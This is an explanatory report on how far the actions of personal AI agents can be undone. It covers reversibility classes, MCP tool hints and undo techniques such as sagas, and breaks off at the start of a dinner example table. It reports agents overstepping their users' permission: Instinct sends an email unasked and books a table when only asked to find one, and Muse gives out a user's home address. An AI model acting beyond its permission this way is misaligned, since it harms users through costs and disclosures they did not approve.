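# How Reversible Are the Everyday Tasks Given to Personal AI Agents?

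## Personal agents and what it takes to undo a task

A personal agent is an AI system that acts in a person's accounts. It can send email from the person's address, edit files, book a restaurant table and spend money. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. When a personal agent makes a mistake, the email has already been sent or the flight has already been charged to the card, and the user has to work out how to reverse it. That can take one click, or a fee and an hour on the phone, and some mistakes cannot be fixed.

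### How an agent acts

A personal agent runs on a language model connected to other programs. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for the word "invoice" or a new calendar entry for Friday at seven. The mail or calendar program carries out the request and returns a result, which the model reads before writing the next call. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes these tools as both sensors and effectors. Fetching a weather forecast gives the agent information about the world, while saving a chart to the user's cloud storage changes it. In its help pages for connected apps, OpenAI similarly distinguishes searching a service from creating or updating information there.

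Only tool calls that change something may need to be undone. An agent looking for a dinner reservation might make thirty calls to read restaurant pages and calendars, then one to book a table. If the booking is wrong, only that last call needs to be undone. Calls that change something can do many kinds of damage. Bansal and colleagues mention unintended spending, a leaked address or card number, and overwritten family photos.

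### The products of late 2026

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, and an agent from the startup Instinct as competing products.

Muse has the largest published usage numbers. Meta announced it on September 8, 2026, in *Introducing Muse* (2026). On October 21, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reported from the same call that about a quarter of them now use it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people. Zuckerberg named shopping and connections to email and calendars as popular uses. More than a quarter of the engaged users who bought things through Muse had an average purchase above $200, so a mistaken order could be expensive.

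OpenAI launched Dots on September 29 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and opened them to the $20 plan worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists plans and regions but not the number of users. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Instinct, a much smaller service that works over text messages and phone calls, passed 100,000 users within weeks of an invitation-only launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026).

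These products also start work without a new request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that an assignment to watch a bill keeps running after the user closes the app. A new Gmail message can also trigger a task. In *Instinct invite*, Neely (2026), an Instinct user, describes an agent that sends a news brief each morning, manages the inbox, books things and makes suggestions, some of which caught Neely off guard.

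TechSpot reports that OpenAI limits a dot's unsolicited background research to read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. Follow-up actions go through separate checks, and purchases need the user's approval.

Agents have still overstepped. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, relays two press reports about Instinct. It sent an email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without consulting her. When another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, it booked a table, which left Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee. TechSpot describes a worse case, in which Muse, without the user's permission, gave their home address to somebody on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over. These three anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but they show that unauthorised actions can differ greatly in how reversible they are.

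### A plane ticket to Japan

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user, not based in Japan, who tells an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues use the story to ask who could have prevented the loss. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company running the assistant could have required explicit approval before any action, the user could have kept purchasing authority to themselves, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. All these steps come before the purchase, but the loss also depended on whether the ticket could still be refunded. If the user had checked sooner, they might have got all their money back.

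A reversibility profile describes that second half by recording, in seven parts, what it would take to reverse a particular mistake. Shavit and colleagues give no prices or deadlines, so suppose the ticket cost $1,400 and the airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours but gave no refund afterwards.

| Part of the profile | What it records | The ticket to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Route back | The steps that reverse the action | Cancel on the airline's website; after a day, plead for an exception |
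| Undo window | How long the route stays open | 24 hours from purchase |
| Cost of undoing | Money and effort the reversal takes | A few minutes |
| Who must cooperate | People or firms whose help the user needs | Inside the window, only the airline's booking system; later, an employee with discretion |
| Residue | What remains after a successful reversal | Two confirmation emails, the airline's copy of the traveller's details, and $1,400 tied up until the refund arrives |
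| Time to notice | How long the user takes to learn of the mistake | More than 24 hours |
| Loss if nothing is done | What an uncorrected mistake costs | $1,400, and no cheesecake |

The airline's rules set the undo window, and the user's habits determine the time to notice. Whether the user gets the money back depends on which is longer. Call the window *W*, the time to notice *N*, the cost of undoing *C*, the residue (in money) *R* and the loss if nothing is done *L*. If *N* is less than *W*, the mistake costs the user *C* + *R* or *L*, whichever is smaller, because the user can choose not to undo it. If *N* is greater than *W*, the mistake costs *L*. For the ticket, the same agent error takes a few minutes to fix if the user notices it within the window and costs $1,400 if the user notices it later.

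The usable window is shorter than the official one when a user needs help from someone else, such as a hotel clerk or a colleague, because the user must reach that person first and the person may refuse. A user who can reverse the action alone can use the whole window. Residue is easy to forget because it remains even after a successful reversal. If an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it, the calendar looks as it did before, but the guests have received two puzzling notices. A full set of answers is enough to place an action on a scale from restorable to irreversible.

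### Severity and permission

The last row of the table measures severity, the harm a mistake does if it isn't corrected. It belongs in the profile because users have to weigh that harm against what a reversal would take when deciding whether to attempt one. Severity doesn't affect whether a reversal is possible, though people often confuse severity with reversibility.

Vogel, for instance, contrasts a mistaken purchase, which may be refundable, with an intimate disclosure, which nobody can take back. But the disclosure is both more harmful and harder to reverse, so the contrast doesn't separate harm from reversibility. Two incidents in the same article separate them better. Nobody could recall Stanton's email once the recipient had read it, but Stanton called it innocuous. Yeh could get out of the dinner booking, but doing so cost $200.

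A $2,000 sofa in the wrong colour is a serious loss if it stays, but the user can get all of the money back if the shop collects returns free of charge for a month. A birthday greeting sent to the wrong cousin is permanent but doesn't matter. The home address that Muse gave out is also permanent, and it might matter a great deal, depending on who received it. A single "risk" score could easily rank the sofa next to the address, even though they need different precautions. Someone needs to check the sofa order within the month, but any useful check on the address has to happen before the message is sent, because checking afterwards achieves very little.

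Giving an agent permission to act doesn't make its mistakes easier to undo. If Stanton had approved that email in advance, it would have been no easier to recall. Approval settings such as those described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* let a user allow one action or all future low-risk ones, but the user still needs to know what a reversal would involve.

One permission can also cover some actions that are easy to undo and others that are not. Since October 27, iCloud users have been able to connect their calendars to ChatGPT so that it can update events (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). An update might fix a typo in a private reminder, which the user can reverse in seconds, or it might move a dinner for twelve. By the time the user moves the dinner back, some guests may have hired a babysitter for the wrong night.

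Vogel recommends that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. This is sensible because it limits what can go wrong, but it doesn't help when an agent with permission to send an email addresses it to the wrong person. Withdrawing permission can stop further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and it doesn't always work cleanly. Vogel cites one tester of Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account, and another who could not get his data deleted.

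### What delegation changes

People also misaddress emails and book the wrong flights when they do these tasks themselves, but they often notice within a second or two because they are looking at the screen. They lose that chance when they delegate the task to an agent.

Speed is part of the problem, because an agent can complete several actions before the user has read about the first, and later actions may depend on earlier ones. If the agent in the Japan story then reserved a hotel and told the user's employer about a week's absence, cancelling the flight would not be enough. The user would have to discover all three mistakes, then persuade different people to reverse each one before its deadline.

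Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent repeats them many times. Shavit and colleagues list among the benefits of agents that one person can take many more actions than before, but this also multiplies errors. Someone who misunderstands a filing rule will probably misplace a document or two before suspecting a mistake, while an agent with the same misunderstanding may work through six hundred. Each file might be simple to move back, but somebody has to find out which files the agent moved and whether any were in the right place to begin with. When every item involves another person, as with forty invitations bearing the wrong date, both the work of undoing the mistake and the effects that remain afterward grow with the number of people.

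An agent that keeps working between conversations will also make some of its mistakes while the user is asleep or at work and may not notice them in time to undo them. Suppose a user reviews the agent's activity once every *T* hours, and mistakes happen at random times in between. If the undo window *W* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a review happens before the window closes is *W*/*T*. For a user who checks once a day, that chance is 1 in 24 with a one-hour window and 1 in 2,880 with a thirty-second window, though thirty seconds is quite useful to someone who has just pressed the button themselves.

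A dot's background research is limited to read-only calls, so it leaves nothing that the user must undo before a deadline. That limit doesn't cover everything a dot does while the user is away, because OpenAI also invites users to define what their dot may do on its own.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that a user who looks will recognise the mistake. Bansal and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and distinguish whether the agent achieved its goal from whether it changed anything else along the way. A user who checks only the goal can miss a side effect. If the cheesecake supplies had also arrived on time, the user might not have noticed the plane ticket until the card statement came.

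There is little data on how long agents' mistakes stay hidden. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold, which lists 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of them. The record covers incidents that a security firm thought worth recording, which are very different from everyday errors such as a misbooked dinner, and it can't include mistakes that nobody noticed. A wrong charge on a card probably surfaces in less than 70 days, though a file in the wrong folder could easily take longer.

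## Classifying actions by how far they can be undone

A reversibility profile has seven parts, which is too many to fill in for every action, so a program that decides whether to allow a tool call needs a shorter label. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes one with five possible values, called Reversibility Classes. The paper was published on November 17, so hardly anyone else has had time to test the classes. But it also assigns them to several hundred real tools, and the results show fairly clearly which classes are easy to assign and which aren't.

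### The five classes

| Class | Name | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing in the outside world | Searching an inbox |
| R1 | Restorable | The user or agent can put the earlier state back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Retitling a private note |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Booking a hotel room with a $30 cancellation fee |
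| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting an account that only customer service can restore |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Giving a stranger the user's home address |

R3 is the untidiest of the five classes. It covers slow recoveries as well as any change to access, passwords and other credentials, service availability, or physical objects. Read literally, this definition puts switching on a smart lamp in the same class as deleting the account. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines two different ideas.

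R1 has the strictest definition, with three conditions. A version history, or a copy saved before the call, must contain the full earlier state. The user, or the agent with the user's access, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent rewrites the opening of a letter in the user's cloud storage. The edit is restorable if the storage service keeps old versions, the user owns the file and nobody else has opened it. If only an administrator at the user's workplace can bring back old versions, the edit fails the second condition. If the user has shared the file with a landlord who has read the new opening, the edit fails the third, even though the user can restore every word. An activity log might record the earlier text, but it neither gives the user the right to restore that text nor changes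 what the landlord has read.

When a call does several things at once, the least reversible effect decides its class. A call that saves a photo to a private album and also posts it publicly is R4. A tool that nobody has classified is also R4 because it could do almost anything, though this will often be too cautious. Whoever runs the agent can lower a class by documenting a reason, except when the action discloses something to an outsider.

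A class contains much less information than a profile. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately leave out severity, so the home address and the birthday greeting sent to the wrong cousin are both classed as irreversible. They also leave out how long it takes to notice a mistake. A tool's record can list an undo window, but the field is optional.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers. A server here is a program that gives agents access to a service. For example, the server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, offers tools for working with that code. They classified 333 tools (62.1%) as having no effect, 31 (5.8%) as restorable, 18 (3.4%) as compensable, 39 (7.3%) as hard to recover and 115 (21.5%) as irreversible.

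Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are irreversible and 15% are restorable. These figures are surprisingly poor for software, where people are used to having an undo button.

The registry probably makes a personal agent's actions look harder to undo than they are. Each tool's basic class reflects the broadest thing it can do. A general tool for writing to a database is R4, even though many of the changes people make with it are easy to reverse. The registry also gives every tool equal weight, however often agents call it. Several of the servers are for programmers, including one for Terraform, which manages cloud infrastructure. We therefore can't use the registry to estimate what share of an agent's everyday mistakes are permanent. Its entries are also still drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance.

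### The safety hints that tools already carry

All 20 servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. Since March 2025, the standard has let developers attach safety hints to their tools. As the official Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, there are four, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- whether the tool only reads
- if it makes changes, whether they can destroy something or only add to it
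- whether repeating the same call is safe
- whether the tool deals with outside parties, which MCP calls an "open world"

If a developer leaves out a hint, an app should assume the worst case. Many servers provide no hints, and apps vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

The hints also depend on the developer's honesty. A server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. When developers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an app could use an untrustworthy flag. The compromise was to require apps to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The July revision of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps that requirement, and the revision's list of changes doesn't mention the four hints.

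Even when the hints are set honestly, an app can't tell from them whether the user can undo an action. The second hint comes closest, but it separates destroying from adding. An email adds a message to somebody's inbox and a dinner booking adds a reservation, so neither is destructive in this sense. Deleting a file is destructive, though the user may be able to restore it from the bin.

To measure the gap, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool that deals with outside parties became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they weren't. They could classify 481 of the 536 tools this way. The class from the hints differed from the one in the registry for 118 of the 481, about a quarter. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

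No combination of hints produces R2, the compensable class. By the registry's standard, all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were therefore misclassified, 11 as irreversible and two as restorable. This is a serious gap for a personal agent, because bookings and purchases with a cancellation fee are compensable.

If an app asked for approval whenever an action was compensable or worse, using the hints instead of the registry would make it ask about 41 tools that are safe enough to run without approval according to the registry. It would also fail to ask about 20 tools that need approval according to the registry. Ten of those 20 are irreversible in the registry but read-only in their hints.

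However, much of the disagreement comes from how the hints were translated into classes, and neither the hints nor the registry is a definitive standard. The hints placed 85 tools higher than the registry did, and 81 of those went into R4 because the translation treats every change involving outside parties as irreversible. A milder rule would remove many of those disagreements and probably create others.

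### One author's check of the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also checked the registry. They picked 150 tools, including every restorable and compensable one, and Sufi reviewed the class of each. He declined to rate two payment tools because there was too little evidence about how they worked. For the other 148, his rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Registry class | Reviewed | Same | Higher | Lower | Not rated |
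|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | – | 0 |
| Restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Compensable | 18 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Irreversible | 34 | 30 | – | 4 | 0 |

The 51% match understates agreement across the registry because the sample contains far more of the difficult middle classes than the registry does. Weighting each class by its actual size gives a match of about 74%, since most tools only read and Sufi rarely disagreed about those. The second row is more worrying because Sufi agreed with the registry about only one of the 31 tools it lists as restorable.

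The differences came from what the reviewer assumed about whether it counts if an outsider might have seen the change, whether the user must be able to recover alone, and whether the rating should allow for the recovery failing. A cautious answer on any of these takes a tool out of the restorable class, because R1 requires all three conditions to hold. Although the class is easy to define, a reviewer with only a tool's description can seldom confirm that an action belongs in it.

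The review can't settle who was right, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that makes the tool write a file. Waghmare and Sufi had planned to measure agreement among three people but didn't, and they say the match rate is not an estimate of accuracy. Still, the match rate suggests that "restorable" is the least trustworthy label when it comes from a list. It is also the most permissive label for an action that changes something, because the paper's suggested policy lets the agent act first and tell the user afterwards.

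### Deadlines and stages

Researchers at Apple and the University of Washington had found two years earlier that a short list of categories was too simple. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, studied what happens when an agent operates a phone by tapping and typing. They began with three kinds of action: those a user can reverse instantly, those that take several steps, and those that need outside help. They then took this list to four workshops with 12 experts in language models, AI safety and software that interprets screens. The experts agreed that reversibility was far more complex than that, and the final version has five kinds:

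- instantly reversible, such as turning dark mode on or off
- reversible in several steps, such as restoring a deleted account after proving ownership
- reversible in several steps before a deadline, such as retracting a message within two minutes
- reversible in different ways at different stages, such as an order that the buyer can cancel before shipping but must send back afterwards
- irreversible without outside help, such as a deleted account that only customer service can restore

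Zhang and colleagues also list three possible results of a rollback. The earlier state may return completely. The original change may leave a trace, as when a shared document keeps the reverted edit in its history. Or the rollback may cause something new, such as an email confirming that an order has been cancelled. A reversibility profile records the last two as residue.

Two of the five kinds in Apple's list depend on when the user tries to reverse the action. Timing is the main thing missing from Reversibility Classes, which would give a shop order the same label however far the parcel had travelled. But Apple's list has no category for an action that nobody can reverse, because even the last kind assumes that customer service could help. The experts did discuss sensitive information that other people can't "unsee", but the taxonomy treats this as an effect on other users, separate from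 reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi do distinguish slow recovery (R3) from impossible recovery (R4).

Zhang and colleagues then studied how much people would mind an agent taking these actions. Fifteen participants used a simulated iPhone to record 250 actions that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators rated the 209 complete recordings. They rated 26.8% as having minimal impact, which meant they would let an agent go ahead without asking. Another 49.3% had moderate impact, which meant they would want to confirm the action or see a summary first. The remaining 23.9% had significant impact, which meant they would want to take over from the agent.

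Participants were looking for actions that could cause problems, so these shares don't describe ordinary phone use. When the same annotators rated samples from two older collections of phone tasks, mostly browsing and searching, they rated only 7.8% of one sample and 1.9% of the other as moderate or higher. The ratings also measure comfort, which depends on severity as well as reversibility. Even when annotators agreed on what an action did, they sometimes disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant.

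Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could make the same judgements. The best, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screen, matched the annotators' impact rating 58.37% of the time, compared with 49.3% for always answering "moderate". Accuracy in classifying the kind of reversibility ranged from 46.56% to 67.13%, depending on the model and the instructions. Models often overestimated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4, for example, rated the impact of clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

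Those models are several generations old, and their figures shouldn't be used to judge a current agent. Newer benchmarks mostly measure something else. *CORA* (2026) introduced Phone-Harm, which assesses safety one screen action at a time, since a single tap can have a permanent result. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which nearly 40% of the tasks concern interaction between agent and user, including whether the agent pauses to ask when it should. The test deliberately includes tasks involving money, private data and irreversible changes. GraceBench, the benchmark in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), measures how reliably agents carry out tasks on real phone apps, but it stops before any payment, order or account change.

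Pausing at the right moment may well be a more useful skill than judging whether an action can be undone. But an agent could learn to ask before every payment without knowing which payments its user could get back. No one appears to have published a repeat of Apple's reversibility test on the models behind today's personal agents, so it is unclear how much they have improved at judging reversibility.

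### The same email under two schemes

An agent emails a guest the wrong time for dinner and then sends a correction. Was the first email reversible?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what an agent should do when the user changes the request halfway through, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. It sorts actions into four classes, none of which corresponds to "hard to recover". An action is compensable if it can't be exactly reversed but a further action leaves the world in a state that is acceptable under the new request. The paper's examples are an email followed by a correction and a ticket that the user can cancel for a fee.

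Under Reversibility Classes, the email is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, their irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Zhai and colleagues agree with Waghmare and Sufi that no planner, however good, can unsend a delivered email, but the two groups disagree about what to count as the email's effect. Zhai and colleagues count the state of the arrangements, so a correction has worked if the guest arrives at the right time. Waghmare and Sufi count what the guest now knows, which a second email can't remove.

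An agent can make both compensable and irreversible mistakes with the same email tool. Sending a guest the wrong dinner time is compensable. It matters only because the guest might act on it, so a prompt correction fixes it with a little embarrassment. Attaching the user's medical results is irreversible, because a second email asking the guest to ignore them would achieve very little and might even draw attention to them.

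An agent has to label an action before it knows what mistake it might make, and the better label depends on what the agent will use it for. Zhai and colleagues use their labels to repair a task after the user has changed it. If email were labeled irreversible there, the agent might never try a correction that would have worked. Waghmare and Sufi use their labels to decide whether a call should run at all. Their suggested policy lets an agent take compensable actions within a budget that the user has approved in advance, so if email were labeled compensable, the agent could send the medical results without asking. For a personal agent deciding whether to send an email, "irreversible" is the safer starting label because it is stricter. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is similarly strict, giving partial credit for compensation and none for external side effects.

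The evidence for the more lenient label is also thin. Zhai and colleagues tested with simulated tools, and a language model judged the results by reading the emails, bookings and payments. No real guest received a proposal, so the tests can't show how often a correction arrives before a guest has bought a train ticket.

Reversibility Classes draws an awkward boundary between notifications that are only a by-product of some other change and messages the agent sends itself. When a notification is a by-product, Waghmare and Sufi classify the action by whether the user can reverse the other change. If an agent moves a dinner in the calendar and the calendar program notifies twelve guests, the class depends on whether the user can move the event back. If the agent emails the same guests the new time, the action is R4. The guests learn the same thing either way and are equally likely to rebook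 a babysitter. Waghmare and Sufi write that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and it was one source of disagreement in Sufi's review.

### Why one tool can belong to several classes

The email example shows that a tool's name isn't enough to determine its class. Some of the missing information is in the arguments, the details the agent fills in when it makes a call. For instance, an email to the user's own address discloses nothing to an outsider.

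Waghmare and Sufi use rules that lower a tool's class for particular arguments. For example, a call that asks a file-editing tool only to preview a change has no effect, so a rule can put it in a lower class. They tested 58 rules covering 40 tools. The program applies the first rule that fits and otherwise keeps the tool's basic class. These rules are easy to get wrong. A database request that begins with the word SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also run a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise writing rules that recognise a specific safe request, because checking requests for dangerous words would miss cases like this.

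Whether an action can be undone also depends on the user's settings. The same edit is restorable in a folder with version history but may be permanent in one without it. In the paper's experiments, reopening a closed browser tab brought back a plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Whoever runs the agent can make some actions restorable by saving a copy first, but the scheme lowers an action's class only once the copy is confirmed.

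A label can also go out of date because of what other people do. The letter in cloud storage stops being restorable when the landlord reads it. An order becomes harder to cancel once the warehouse ships it, and a mistaken edit becomes riskier to reverse once a colleague has added useful text below it, because restoring the old copy would delete that text. These changes don't appear in the original tool call, so an agent would need to check that the label still applies before relying on it later.

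The Model Context Protocol's tool hints can't express changes in how easily an action can be undone, because a developer sets them once for the whole tool. The protocol's interest group on these hints has listed as an open question whether to add hints that can change between calls. With those, a shop could mark an order as freely cancellable before the parcel leaves and as return-only afterward.

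## How software undoes an action

Software can undo a change only if it first stored a reversing command, a copy of the old version or the deleted item itself. Some programs instead delay an action so that the user can cancel it. Once an action has reached someone outside the system, an agent can usually only compensate for it with another action.

### Inverse commands and saved copies

Most editors keep a stack of inverse commands. When the user types a word, the program inserts it and adds the opposite command, deleting that word at that position, to the top of the stack. Pressing undo runs the top command and removes it from the stack, so changes are undone in reverse order. This takes little storage, but each inverse has to contain whatever the original command destroyed. Restoring a deleted paragraph requires its text, and restoring a photo that was turned black and white requires all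 its colours, so the program might as well keep the old photo.

The undo stack fails when something changes the document without recording the change there. If an agent edits a file through the storage service while the user has it open, the user's stack may hold instructions for text that has since moved. Most programs also discard the stack when they close, which may happen before the user has read the agent's work.

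Archer, Conway and Schneider published an influential model of undo in a 1984 article on how users of interactive systems recover from mistakes. *Reflections on Undo* describes the model as having separate streams for the user's history, the active script and pending actions. The active script contains the commands now in effect. Undo moves a command from the active script to the pending stream, where the user can reapply it. The history only grows, because an undo is also a user action.

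A program can undo an action without knowing how to reverse it by saving a copy of the whole document, folder or disk beforehand, then replacing the current version with that copy. This takes more space than storing the steps to reverse each action, but it works even when nobody knows exactly what went wrong, as after a bad software update. It also erases any changes made since the copy was saved, such as a colleague's additions to a shared file.

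### Undoing one step among many

Suppose an agent adds an unwanted sentence about parking to a letter and then makes four good edits. With a plain undo stack, the user has to undo the four good edits before removing the sentence. Selective undo removes the sentence and keeps the later edits.

To undo an earlier action while keeping later ones, the program must store each command with its inverse and track how later commands affect that inverse. If the agent inserted a sentence at character 200 and later added 50 characters above it, the program can work out that the sentence now starts at character 250 and delete it there. But if the agent also rewrote half the sentence to include the price of a taxi, the program can't remove the original sentence and keep the later edit intact, so it has to ask the user what to keep.

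When several people edit the same document, it isn't obvious whose last action the undo button should reverse. Abowd and Dix (1992) studied this problem in *Giving undo attention*, combining formal models with an analysis of how users understand undo. *Alas I am Undone* takes from their work the idea that undo is the user's intention rather than a function of the system.

That idea suits agents well because an agent is in effect another editor. A user who says "undo that" after an agent has made forty changes in three files probably wants all forty reversed, but wants to keep the paragraph they typed in the meantime. To do this, the software has to record who made each change and which request it belonged to.

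### Bins and holds

Deleting a file to the bin only moves it. The system records the file's original location and moves it back if the user asks. This fails if somebody has emptied the bin, the bin's time limit has passed, or the agent used a tool that deletes files permanently.

A hold delays an action so that the user can still cancel it, like the short send delay in some email programs. If the user cancels in time, the program discards the message and there is nothing to clean up, because no one else has seen it. Once the hold ends, it offers no protection. The delay can also be a nuisance when the action is urgent, and an agent shouldn't act as though the held step were complete. For example, it shouldn't tell guests where to meet while the table booking is still on hold.

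### An email server that can go back in time

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email server with an undo function for the people who run it. The server combines saved copies, a log and a hold. An operator might set up a spam filter badly and lose a day of everyone's mail. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove the faulty filter but also lose any mail that had arrived since.

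Their method has three steps:

1. **Rewind:** the system restores a saved copy of the whole server, including its operating system.
2. **Repair:** the operator fixes the filter, or changes anything else.
3. **Replay:** the system repeats, on the repaired server, what users and outside senders did after the saved copy.

A separate program logs each request before the mail server processes it. The log records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, because a faulty server may have done something else. Mail servers often identify messages by their position in a folder. A repair can change that position, so the program gives each message a permanent identifier.

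Replay can contradict what people have already seen. Suppose a user reads a message at ten, and the operator then rewinds the system to nine and repairs the spam filter, which now removes that message. Brown and Patterson's system ignores most such differences, since the purpose of the repair is to correct the past. If the user saw the earlier version, however, the system puts a note in the mailbox to explain the change. If the user had deleted a message after reading it and replay changes its text, the reason for deleting it may no longer apply, so the system cancels the deletion and tells the user.

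Outside senders are harder to handle. When a server rejects a message, it sends the sender a failure notice. The sender might then phone or write to someone else, so delivering the original message later could cause confusion. Brown and Patterson's system therefore immediately sends a provisional notice that the server will keep trying, and holds the final notice, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the server within that time, the message arrives normally. Once the final notice goes out, replay never delivers the message, even if the repaired server would accept it.

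All this was practical even in 2003. In tests with simulated users, the system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and the log took up about 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users. Rewinding a server with 10,000 users took almost ten minutes. Brown and Patterson hadn't yet tested whether operators recovered better with the system, and they explicitly declined to attempt unsending email.

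### Sagas

The theory of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing and locks the records involved until the transaction finishes. This works badly for a transaction that takes hours, because anyone else who needs those records has to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller ones, which they called a saga.

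Each small transaction T comes with a compensating transaction C. The database guarantees that one of two things will happen. Either the whole saga succeeds:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or it stops after some step *j* and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation differs from restoring a saved copy, as the paper's airline example shows. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. If the saga fails, its compensation subtracts one, leaving 42. Restoring the saved figure of 40 would erase the other two customers' bookings.

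For each step, the system must record which compensating program to run and the details it needs, such as the flight and the seat. It must also store the program itself somewhere that survives a crash. Even so, other customers can see the partial results of a saga before it fails. Someone who found the flight full may have booked with another airline, and cancelling the seat doesn't undo that booking.

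Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a saga doesn't need a compensation for its last step, because the saga is complete once that step succeeds. If a task includes one step that nobody can reverse, that step should therefore come last.

### From databases to agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied several of these methods to language models. They argued that people often find it easier to check an action's result than to check its code in advance, provided they can undo the result.

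GoEX pairs each action with an undo action. When an agent calls a web service, GoEX looks up the reversing call in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe their philosophy as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one error is too many for a large payment. Developers can avoid this by filling in the table themselves, though their entries can also contain mistakes. For example, a sent Slack message is reversed by deleting it, but if the delete command takes the number of messages to delete, too high a number would delete other people's messages too.

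For databases, GoEX can run a reversing command or hold the transaction open until the user accepts it. For files, it uses Git, a program that stores past versions, but only within one chosen folder. GoEX could also copy an email before deleting it. Where no undo exists, it limits what the agent may do, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues also suggest giving each agent session an identifier, so that a service could find everything the agent did and roll it back together.

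The paper describes a design but does not measure how often the undo actions worked. It also treats deleting a Slack message as undoing the send, without addressing whether a colleague has already read it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, with two flights, two hotels and a train. For each booking, the system stores the inputs and results, the agent's reasoning, the confirmation number, and the cancellation policy and deadline. If the flight home turns out to be too expensive, the system can cancel the earlier bookings in reverse order, paying any fees. It also records which bookings depend on which others, so it can find the ones the problem affects and replan only those.

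Chang and Geng tested this on scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving after one flight is delayed, not on real bookings. The puzzles are reasonable tests of whether a system can keep track of a changing plan, but none involved a hotel refusing a refund.

An agent can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, searches a handwritten list for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the agent's call if the score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service, average task scores rose with POLAR in only eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models did better at airline tasks, but the retail score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A likely reason is that customers often want things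 that are hard to reverse. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so it may still be worth using where mistakes are very expensive.

### A dinner in reverse

On Monday, a user asks an agent to arrange a Friday dinner for eight people. The agent searches for restaurants, drafts an invitation, and then takes three steps that affect others.

| Step | What the agent stores | How the agent undoes it | What remains |
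|---|---|---|---|
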